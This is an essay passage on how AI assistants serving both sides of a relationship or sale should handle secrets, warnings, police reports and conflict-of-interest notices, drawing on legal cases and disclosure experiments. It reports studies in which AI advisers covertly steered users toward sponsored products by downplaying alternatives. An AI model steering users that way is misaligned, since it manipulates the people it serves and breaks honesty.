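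These decisions conflict less than they seem to, because Florida had no exception for fraud like New Jersey's and the Florida husband had confided in his lawyer directly. The American Law Institute's restatement of the law governing lawyers, which the New Jersey court discussed, takes a middle position. Where the clients have made no agreement about secrets, the lawyer may tell the endangered client if the risk is immediate and large enough to outweigh the other client's interest in secrecy. Suppose a husband wants to provide for a secret child. The lawyer may tell his wife if he uses much of what she expects to inherit, but may keep quiet if he uses money he had meant for charity.

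New Jersey has the better argument when the adviser's own work carries out the deception, as it did when the wife signed the will the firm had drafted. But Florida's argument for a clear rule matters more for an assistant with a billion users, because they can't predict how a model will balance their interests in each case. The restatement, the D.C. Bar and the New Jersey court all recommend agreeing at the outset what the lawyer will share, and a company can agree with users on what the assistant will share before a joint session begins.

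Many couples therapists have a "no secrets" policy. They tell both partners at the start that they won't keep what one partner tells them privately from the other if it matters to the therapy. This prevents a therapist from spending months helping a wife rebuild trust while concealing her husband's continuing affair. However, a partner who knows the policy may hide the affair from the therapist as well. The policy can also be dangerous if one partner is violent. A woman who says privately that she is afraid of her husband needs to know that the therapist won't repeat it to him, so the policy should have an exception for safety.

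### When silence could cost a life

Keeping a secret can endanger someone's life even if nobody intends harm. In 1956 David Spaulding, aged 20, was badly hurt in a car crash in Minnesota and sued the drivers. A doctor working for the defence found an aneurysm, a bulge in the main artery from the heart, that could burst and kill him. Spaulding's own doctors had missed it. The defence lawyers settled his claim for $6,500 without mentioning the aneurysm. He lived with it for nearly two years before a check-up for the army reserve revealed it and a surgeon operated.

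In *Spaulding v. Zimmerman* (1962), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld an order cancelling the settlement. Spaulding had been a minor under the law of the time, so a court had to approve the settlement, and the defence lawyers knew that it did not take the aneurysm into account. But Spaulding could reopen his claim only because he had survived, and the judges accepted that perhaps no legal or ethical rule had required the lawyers to tell him about the aneurysm.

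*Professional Secrecy and Its Exceptions* (Cramton and Knowles, 1998) reports that the lawyers had not asked their own clients whether to tell Spaulding about the danger. One client was John Zimmerman, aged 19, whose family employed Spaulding and had been driving him home from work. The Zimmermans might well have wanted him to know. But their insurer had chosen and paid their lawyer, and disclosure would have exposed the insurer to a larger claim. An assistant should therefore ask its user rather than assume that they want a dangerous secret kept, especially if its company would benefit from silence.

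Doctors have promised secrecy since the Hippocratic Oath of the fourth century BC, as *Trends in Confidentiality and Disclosure* recounts. The best-known modern limit on that promise comes from the California Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California*. Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told a university therapist that he intended to kill a woman readily identifiable as Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her in 1969.

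The court held that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, telling the police or doing something else. A dissenting judge thought that patients would confide less, therapists would treat fewer dangerous people, and violence might increase. The majority considered that risk too speculative to outweigh a life. That seems right for a threat against a particular person, but the dissent is more persuasive when threats are vaguer. Telling the police may also not be enough, since Poddar killed Tarasoff after his therapist had told them about him.

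### From refusing to reporting

These cases suggest six possible responses. The list below runs roughly from mildest to strongest and applies them to a man who is deceiving or endangering a woman he is dating.

| Response | What the assistant or its company does | What she learns |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to help deceive | Won't write a message that supports his lie | Nothing |
| Urge him to tell her | Explains why she needs to know and offers to help him say it | What he decides to tell her |
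| Stop helping one or both | Ends its work on the relationship | Possibly that something is wrong |
| Warn in general terms | Advises her to check what he has told her | That there is some reason for doubt |
| Warn specifically | Tells her the secret | The secret |
| Report to authorities | Gives the facts to the police or a health service | Whatever they choose to tell her |

An assistant can almost always refuse to help deceive, because refusing doesn't reveal the secret to anyone. The North Carolina State Bar applies the same principle to a lawyer who has written wills for a couple. The lawyer may not change one spouse's will without the other's knowledge if the change would harm the other.

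Reporting is at the bottom of the table because of what it can do to the man, but the woman may learn less from it than from a direct warning. Under the Australian rules that applied to Dr Harvey, doctors could notify the state's head of health of a danger, and that official could then advise a person at risk about precautions.

### How stopping can give the secret away

English courts may require an adviser who can't satisfy both clients to stop acting, but a sudden stop can alert the client who doesn't know the secret. In its first draft, the Florida committee told the lawyer to withdraw quietly and cite "professional obligations". The lawyers who had asked for the opinion objected that this was unfair to the wife and might mislead her. In the final version, the lawyer tells both spouses that a conflict of interest has arisen. The committee accepted that the wife might then guess the secret.

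A rough calculation shows how much she could infer from the assistant stopping. Suppose an assistant helps 10,000 couples who met through a dating service, and in 200 of them the man is hiding a marriage. It stops helping all 200 of those couples, and also 1% of the other 9,800 (98 couples) for unrelated reasons, such as a technical fault. Of the 298 women who see it stop, 200 are dating a married man, so the chance that any one of them is doing so has risen from 2% to 67%. The company could hide the signal only by also ending help for many more couples who had done nothing wrong.

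Separate agents largely avoid this problem. The man's agent can refuse to help him lie while the woman's agent, which has no access to his chats, keeps helping her. A shared assistant that knows he is married can't honestly keep helping her plan a future with him, because it would knowingly be giving her bad advice. It should therefore stop helping both of them with the relationship and tell them both that it can no longer help fairly.

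The AI matchmaker may also have to withdraw something it has already told the woman. The D.C. Bar lets a departing lawyer disown a document that contains a material falsehood if others may still rely on it and be harmed, but does not let the lawyer explain why. Similarly, if the matchmaker has described the man as single, it should tell her that it no longer stands by that description.

### A hidden marriage

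Suppose a man tells his assistant that he is married. A woman wants to know if he is single, and he asks the assistant to reassure her that he is. The assistant should refuse and encourage him to tell her the truth. If he won't, it should stop helping him pursue her, though it can still help him with unrelated tasks, such as his tax return.

The assistant should not contact her. The lie could hurt her badly, but she is probably not in physical danger, and the assistant may have misunderstood the situation. He might be separated, or she might already know about an open marriage and be asking about something else. If she asks her assistant whether he is married, it can truthfully say that it doesn't discuss other people's conversations and can't vouch for him. It can also explain how to check, as it would for anyone.

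A dating service has more responsibility because it presents its members to other people. If it requires members to be single, it should suspend a man's profile once it has good evidence that he isn't, and give him a chance to reply. It also needs to correct what it has told women about him.

### A hidden infection

Suppose one user has HIV and says he won't tell the other before they have unprotected sex. The assistant must not help him fake a test result. It should urge him to speak to his partner and to a clinic, and could help him work out what to say.

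The danger depends on facts the assistant can't check. Someone whose treatment has reduced the virus to an undetectable level does not pass HIV on through sex, while someone without treatment may. The legal duty to tell a partner varies from place to place. A clinic can test and treat him and, in many places, arrange for someone to notify a partner without naming him.

ASHM's *Counselling obligations and duty of care to a sexual partner*, an Australian clinical guide, draws a similar lesson from the Sydney case. It lists among the doctors' failures that they didn't seek advice from an HIV specialist or the health department, and didn't report the man to the department although the law allowed it. A general chatbot doesn't have a doctor's relationship with a health department, so in most cases it should only strongly urge a user like him to get help. A company that runs a sexual health service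 should have a way to pass urgent cases to a clinician.

The assistant can also protect the woman without using his secret. It could advise everyone who asks about stopping protection to get tested and receive the results with their partner. If a couple asks it to explain their tests, it should first ask each of them whether the other may see their results.

### A stated plan of violence

If one user says he will attack the other when they meet on Friday, her safety matters more than his privacy. The assistant should refuse to help with anything that could further the attack, such as finding her address. It can try to calm him and direct him to crisis services. But it makes no sense to urge him to tell her, and nobody should wait to see whether he changes his mind.

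The company's staff should review the conversation immediately and call the police if the threat looks credible. If a dating service arranged the meeting, it should also cancel the date and tell the woman not to meet the man, since she might otherwise arrange another date with him directly. The service should speak to the police before warning her if it can do so quickly, because a badly timed warning might reach him too.

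A general chatbot may not know who she is. Even if it does, an automated message could appear on a phone he can read. A trained person can therefore judge how to reach her much better than the model can.

### How sure can an assistant be?

An assistant usually has only one person's words to go on, and they may be part of a novel, a joke or a lie. If it warned people whenever a user accused someone, a jilted man could scare off his former girlfriend's next match by telling the assistant that she had an infection. A job candidate could claim that a rival had forged references. The accusers would not have to make their claims in public or answer questions about them.

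A simple comparison shows how the right response depends on the possible harm. Let $p$ be the chance that an accusation is true, $H$ the harm that a warning would prevent if it is true, and $C$ the harm that the warning would do if it is false. Warning is better than silence when

$$pH>(1-p)C,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{H+C}.$$

If a false accusation would do as much harm as silence about a true one, the assistant should speak only when the accusation is more likely true than false. If silence would be 20 times as harmful, a 5% chance is enough. This rule favours acting on weak evidence of a murder plan but requires much stronger evidence of deception in a marriage. However, it leaves out people who stop confiding in the assistant because they fear being reported, some of whom it might have talked out of doing harm.

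Scale makes mistakes harder to avoid. Suppose 1.2 billion people use an assistant in a week and one in a million is planning violence. If a detector caught 90% of these 1,200 people and wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of the rest, it would raise 1,080 correct alarms and about 120,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% would be correct. If human reviewers then kept 90% of the correct alarms and dismissed 99% of the false ones, 972 correct and 1,200 false alarms would remain. Even after this review, a company that reported everyone still flagged to the police would be wrong more than half the time.

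### What AI companies report to the police

A mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026 showed the harm that silence can do. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), which argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats, reports that eight people died and 27 were injured. The suspect had described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT the year before. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account, and about a dozen employees reviewed the posts. The company banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI explained that it had not identified "credible and imminent planning".

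OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. The Next Web (2026) reported in April that a user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company will consider a referral. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it would refer the same conversations to the police under the new policy. The change was voluntary, and Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats.

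OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* says the company investigates cases more closely when they show signs of serious real-world harm, and consults mental health and behavioural experts on difficult ones. The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Most other enforcement involves only OpenAI and the user, who may lose the account. The company's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, also warn that users who break its rules can lose access.

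OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). That is roughly one for every six million people who use its products in a week. Rijo notes that OpenAI gave no baseline for judging the figure. To judge whether the threshold for referral is sensible, outsiders would need to know how many cases staff reviewed and how many referrals proved justified.

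Anthropic also reports some users. Wilkins (2026) writes in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* that a Florida woman faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, including one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa criticises Anthropic for not publishing a threshold for either.

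These practices concern violence and mostly involve sending information to the police. Under *Tarasoff*, it also matters whether anyone has protected the person under threat. OpenAI says that in some sensitive cases it may contact others who are "best positioned to help", which might include her. If she also has an account, the company may already have her email address, and it should decide in advance who will contact her if the police do not.

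## What should users be told, and does their consent settle the matter?

A company that may report a user's threats to the police, or advise the person he is dealing with, should tell him so before he confides in its assistant. Dr Harvey needed to ask the couple in Sydney how they wanted their HIV results before there were any results. In the same way, the seller of a flat needs to know what will happen to her lowest price before she types it. She should know:

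- whether the assistant may also be helping the buyer
- whether it represents her or is neutral
- what it will keep private, from whom, and with what exceptions
- what it won't do for her, such as bluff or, if it is neutral, suggest a price
- who pays the company, and whether the payment depends on the sale
- where she can get help from someone else

People rarely work these things out for themselves. About seven in ten American home buyers in the FTC's survey wrongly thought that the seller's sub-agent represented them. The company can't rely on its model to explain these things either. *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* (Owens and Law, 2026) describes tests in which AI models mostly nudged users towards more expensive sponsored products and didn't disclose that someone had paid for the placement.

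### A notice for the flat sale

A general chatbot that keeps a separate memory for each user might show the seller this notice:

> The buyer may be using this assistant too. In this chat it works only for you. It can't see the buyer's chats, and the buyer's assistant can't see yours. It won't lie to the buyer. We earn nothing from your sale. If you would like independent advice, you can ask an estate agent.

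It takes about 15 seconds to read and mentions all six points, but parts of it are misleading. "Can't see yours" is true of the buyer's assistant, but the seller may think it means nobody else will read her chats. The company's staff might read them if she seemed dangerous, and the company might train its next model on them. "We earn nothing from your sale" omits that the company would like to sell both her and the buyer a better model for the negotiation. The suggestion to ask an estate agent is also poor, because estate agents have other clients too, as in Kelly's case in Bermuda.

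The seller may also not realise what "won't lie" could cost her. A plainer version would be "If you tell it you would accept £400,000, it won't tell the buyer that you would refuse."

Correcting all this would roughly double the length of the notice, and fewer people would read it. The company could instead show the first three sentences at the start and the rest when it becomes relevant. When the seller first mentions a price, for example, the assistant could explain who can see it. This reveals nothing about the buyer, because only the seller's own words trigger the explanation.

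A shared assistant that receives both price limits needs a different notice because it works for both users. It could tell them: "This assistant is helping both of you but doesn't represent either of you. It won't advise either of you on what to offer or accept."

### How a warning can reveal a secret

The company that runs an assistant can expose one user by warning another about a conflict of interest. Suppose an employee asks the assistant how to negotiate a job offer from a rival firm. Her manager then asks the same assistant how to handle her annual review, and the company warns him that the assistant is also advising her. He now knows that she has been asking it about work, and he may guess that she is thinking of leaving.

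If the company warns people only when there is a conflict, the absence of a warning also gives them information. Suppose half of all sellers use the assistant, and the company reliably warns every buyer whose seller does. Each buyer then knows whether his seller is a user by whether he gets a warning. If the warning arrives an hour after he makes an offer, he can also infer that she is asking the assistant how to respond.

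The problem gets worse if the company tries to obtain properly informed consent. To decide whether he minds the conflict, the buyer might need to know that the seller has to move by June, a fact she wants to hide from him. Lawyers can face the same difficulty, and must then decline to act for both clients.

The company can avoid it by choosing the right time to tell people:

| When the company tells users | What a user learns about the other person | Where this works best |
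|---|---|---|
| At sign-up, in the same words for everyone | Nothing | General chatbots with separate memories |
| When a conflict appears | That the other person is a user, and perhaps when they asked for help | Marketplaces that openly supply both sides' agents |
| Before a joint session, with both users' consent | That the other person is willing to take part | Shared assistants and neutral intermediaries |

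A general notice at sign-up is the safest option, but also the easiest to ignore. A buyer who read it two years ago may not remember it when he makes an offer. The company could repeat the notice whenever someone asks for help with a negotiation, as long as it does this for every user.

Consent before a joint session works best if the users themselves arrange the session. The seller can invite the buyer, so the company doesn't have to reveal that she has an account. The company should also offer everyone the same terms. If users could choose which subjects to keep private, and a man excluded health before a session with his girlfriend, she would wonder what he was hiding.

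Agents that contact other people raise a related problem. Guidelines from the European Commission (2026) on the EU's AI Act call for an AI agent to disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for. This is usually harmless. The seller of a flat, for example, expects to know who wants to buy it. But a developer who is buying several neighbouring plots may want to stay anonymous, since the owners could demand more if they knew his plan. A human agent might bid for him without naming him, but the guidelines, read literally, would stop his AI agent from doing the same.

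### Do people make good use of a disclosure?

The best-known experiment on disclosing conflicts of interest found that disclosure left people worse off. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) argues that disclosure can make advisers more biased while listeners correct too little for the bias. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the full design and results.

The 147 student participants guessed the value of six jars of coins. Advisers examined each jar closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Each then wrote a suggested value for an "estimator", who saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. In one group the advisers did too, but in the other two they earned more if the estimator guessed too high. In one of these two groups, a note under the advice disclosed how the adviser was paid.

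| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's own private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the estimator knew about the conflict. Cain suggests that an adviser may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned, or may exaggerate to make up for the discount he expects. After the disclosure, estimators discounted the advice by about $2.50 more, but the advice had risen by $4.

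The average guesses in the last column are close to the jars' average value of $18.16, but individual guesses varied widely and had larger errors. People also tended to undervalue the jars even when nobody had a reason to mislead them, so inflated advice sometimes helped by accident. Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, who estimated the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. They had better information, and each pair worked together for four rounds. Estimators discounted the advice significantly when they knew about the conflict, but disclosure affected people's earnings much as it had in the first experiment.

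*Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) discusses other researchers' experiments in which disclosure reduced bias because listeners learned the true values afterwards or could punish bad advice. Cain and Banker object that advisers in these experiments knew the right answer within a narrow range, so anyone who went outside it was plainly lying, but real advisers can usually claim that they meant well. The objection is persuasive for the flat sale, because a seller who gets £405,000 can't tell whether better advice would have brought her £415,000.

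Disclosure may also change how advisers see their job. Sah (2023), in *The paradox of disclosure*, reviews studies in which disclosure improved advice when professional norms put the client first, and made it worse when those norms favoured profit. Advisers may also avoid conflicts they would have to disclose. This could be the best argument for making AI companies disclose their fees, since a company might drop a 1% cut of each sale rather than mention it to every buyer. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, add that mandatory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

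### Trusting less but obeying more

Disclosure can also pressure people to follow advice they distrust. In one experiment that Sah describes, a man offered ferry passengers who completed a survey either $5 or entry into a lottery that was worth less on average. Only 8% chose the lottery when he gave no advice, and 20% did when he recommended it. When he also admitted that he would get a bonus if they chose it, 42% did. The passengers trusted him less, but they didn't want to cost him his bonus or imply that he was biased.

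Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found the same pattern in six experiments. In one, people chose between two lotteries, one worth more than twice as much as the other. Most advisers with a conflict recommended the worse one. When advisers hid the conflict, 52% of people followed their advice, and when advisers disclosed it, 81% did. In a later experiment, 84% followed the advice if the adviser disclosed the conflict, but only 52% if someone else did. A third party's disclosure therefore removed the extra pressure, but people still took the bad advice about as often as when they knew nothing about the conflict.

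People may worry less about offending software, so this pressure could be weaker with an AI assistant. But a disclosure can also make an adviser seem more expert. In a study of men with early prostate cancer, 71% of those whose surgeon had admitted to a bias towards surgery had the operation, compared with 26% of the other men. Sah and colleagues then showed about 450 men a video of an actor playing a surgeon. The admission raised the share choosing surgery from 65% to 74%, and the men who heard it had more trust in his expertise. An AI company that tells users it has advised both sides in a million sales might impress them with its experience.

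Written notices from an institution seem to do less harm, but also little good. *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021) studied 1,903 patients whose doctors had earned more than $20,000 from industry in the past year. Patients who got a letter about this before their appointment knew more about the payments afterwards, but they trusted their doctors just as much as other patients did and missed no more appointments. Only 6% of those who remembered the letter said it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

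The wording of a disclosure may matter. *Disclosures About Disclosures* reports that people discounted advice more when the adviser added that the law required the disclosure, partly because he seemed less trustworthy. A similar statement in an AI company's notice could help keep users from taking the notice as a sign of unusual honesty.

### A test with AI advisers

Labels did little to protect people from a biased AI adviser. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be "sponsored". 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book when an ordinary search page ranked those books higher, and 61.2% did when an AI adviser had instructions to promote them.

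Another group got the same kind of adviser but was warned that it would promote some books, and each of those books had a "Sponsored" label. Even so, 55.5% chose a sponsored book. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, though the data are compatible with a drop of up to about 12 percentage points. The groups also took part a few weeks apart, which makes the comparison a little less reliable.

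Unlike the advisers in the coin experiment, the models did not push harder when there was a label. Their most effective tactics seem to have been raising doubts about the other books or describing those books flatly. A label on the sponsored book doesn't help much against these tactics, because it doesn't show the reader what the adviser has left out about the others.

Choosing a free e-book matters much less than selling a flat, and people might take a warning more seriously if £10,000 were at stake. The advisers in all these experiments also had a reason to favour one answer, and none of them was advising an opposing client. So the results apply most directly to notices about fees and sponsored products. They give less reason to doubt a simple notice that the assistant is neutral and won't suggest a price, because the user doesn't have to guess how biased the advice is.

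### When consent means little

Consent means little if people agree to terms they haven't read. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that disclosure helps only people who have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it. They also note that an AI agent may accept a website's terms without asking its user. A buyer's agent could therefore agree to a notice that the company that runs it also represents the seller, and the buyer would never see the notice.

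Even someone who reads a warning may not benefit from it. Cain describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some got a vague warning that the person suggesting the figure might be trying to influence them. Others learned whether that person wanted to push their answers up or down. Neither warning made a significant difference to their answers.

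A company should therefore check what users understood instead of counting how many clicked "I agree". It could ask a sample of users whether the assistant represents them and whether it may also be helping the other side. If most get this wrong, as American home buyers did, the company shouldn't rely on their consent.

Users also need a comparable alternative. A candidate who can apply for a job only through a platform's assistant hasn't really chosen it, and neither has a buyer whose only other option is a lawyer he can't afford. Sah cites evidence that people trust their first adviser more when a second opinion is costly. Someone with no alternative may therefore put up with a conflict of interest and also stop worrying about it.

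Inequality between the two users can also put pressure on one of them to consent. If a landlord suggests that he and his tenant use a shared assistant to agree next year's rent, she may fear that refusing will look like distrust or lose her the flat. In one of the lottery experiments, the share of people following the adviser fell from 88% to 50% when they could change their minds after he had left. The company should similarly let the tenant answer in private and change her mind later. The landlord will still find out if she refuses, so the company should also present separate sessions as an equally normal choice.

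Interests can also change after both users have agreed. Suppose the buyer and seller settle on £415,000 and let a shared assistant handle the paperwork. The seller tells it that she has already committed to another house. Then a survey finds damp that will cost £12,000 to repair, and they start bargaining again. What the seller told the assistant shows that she can't easily pull out of the sale. She agreed to share information for the paperwork, so the assistant shouldn't use it when helping with the new negotiation.

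If the company asks both users to renew their consent because of something one of them said in private, the request may reveal that something has happened. It would be safer to ask at fixed stages, such as after every survey and before every exchange of contracts, even if nothing has changed. At each stage, either user could move to a separate session.

### Should people be allowed to agree to it?

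These weaknesses might seem to justify banning any assistant from serving both sides. Owens and Law write that an estate agent can't represent both the buyer and the seller, although most American states allow this if the agent discloses it.

A ban would also take away help that people want. A couple separating amicably may prefer one assistant that helps them divide their furniture to two that argue over it. Most pairs in Yang and Nyarko's experiment accepted the changes a neutral AI proposed to their deals. If the ban extended to separate agents from one company, the second person to ask would be refused, and the company would have to search private chats to enforce the ban.

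Users' consent can reasonably settle what a shared assistant keeps private and which tasks it does not take on, provided that they can easily refuse. A company can make refusal easy by offering each user a separate agent in the same app at no extra cost. A tenant who could use a separate agent but still prefers the shared assistant has made a real choice.

An assistant that knows both sides' limits can't give both of them full advice on price, even if they consent, so a company shouldn't offer this however clear the notice is. Consent is also a poor defence for hidden steering, because the experiments suggest that people can't correct for bias even when they know about it. Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, which would protect users whether or not they read the notice.

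### What the law requires in late 2026

Current laws mostly require companies to disclose that a chatbot is an AI. In the European Union, this duty has applied since 2 August 2026, according to Paul, Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content*. Companies are exempt if a reasonably observant person would find it obvious that the chatbot is an AI. In its guidelines, the Commission also expects agents to disclose whom they act for, though courts have the final say on what the law means.

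The EU duty covers only direct contact between an AI system and a person. If a man copies a message from ChatGPT and sends it to a match himself, the company doesn't have to tell the match. Clara Sullivan, the student who wouldn't reply to AI-written messages, would therefore get no warning under this rule.

In the United States, the duties vary by state. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, count 11 states that had passed chatbot laws by June 2026. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management* describes a common rule that a chatbot must disclose that it isn't human if a user could reasonably think it was. Maine has had such a law for consumer transactions since September 2025. New York's law on AI companions, in effect since 5 November 2025, requires regular reminders that the user is talking to an AI (Orrick, *2026 State Chatbot Laws*, 2026). In Utah, according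 to DLA Piper (2026), a seller that uses generative AI must disclose this if a consumer asks, and members of state-regulated professions must do so at the start of high-risk interactions.

Oregon and Washington have passed laws on companion chatbots that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mayer Brown's *Oregon and Washington Join California in Enacting Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

Duties to disclose conflicts of interest are much less developed. Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that AI companies had no requirement to disclose these conflicts and no standard method for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission's guidelines on endorsements call for disclosing connections that could affect how much weight people give a recommendation. In theory the guidelines should cover AI agents, but it is unclear whether regulators will enforce them that way. The duty of loyalty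 that Genasci Smith and colleagues want and Senator Warner's AI AGENT Act were both still proposals in August. A company can therefore tell a seller that she is talking to an AI, as the AI disclosure laws require, without mentioning that the AI may also be advising her buyer.
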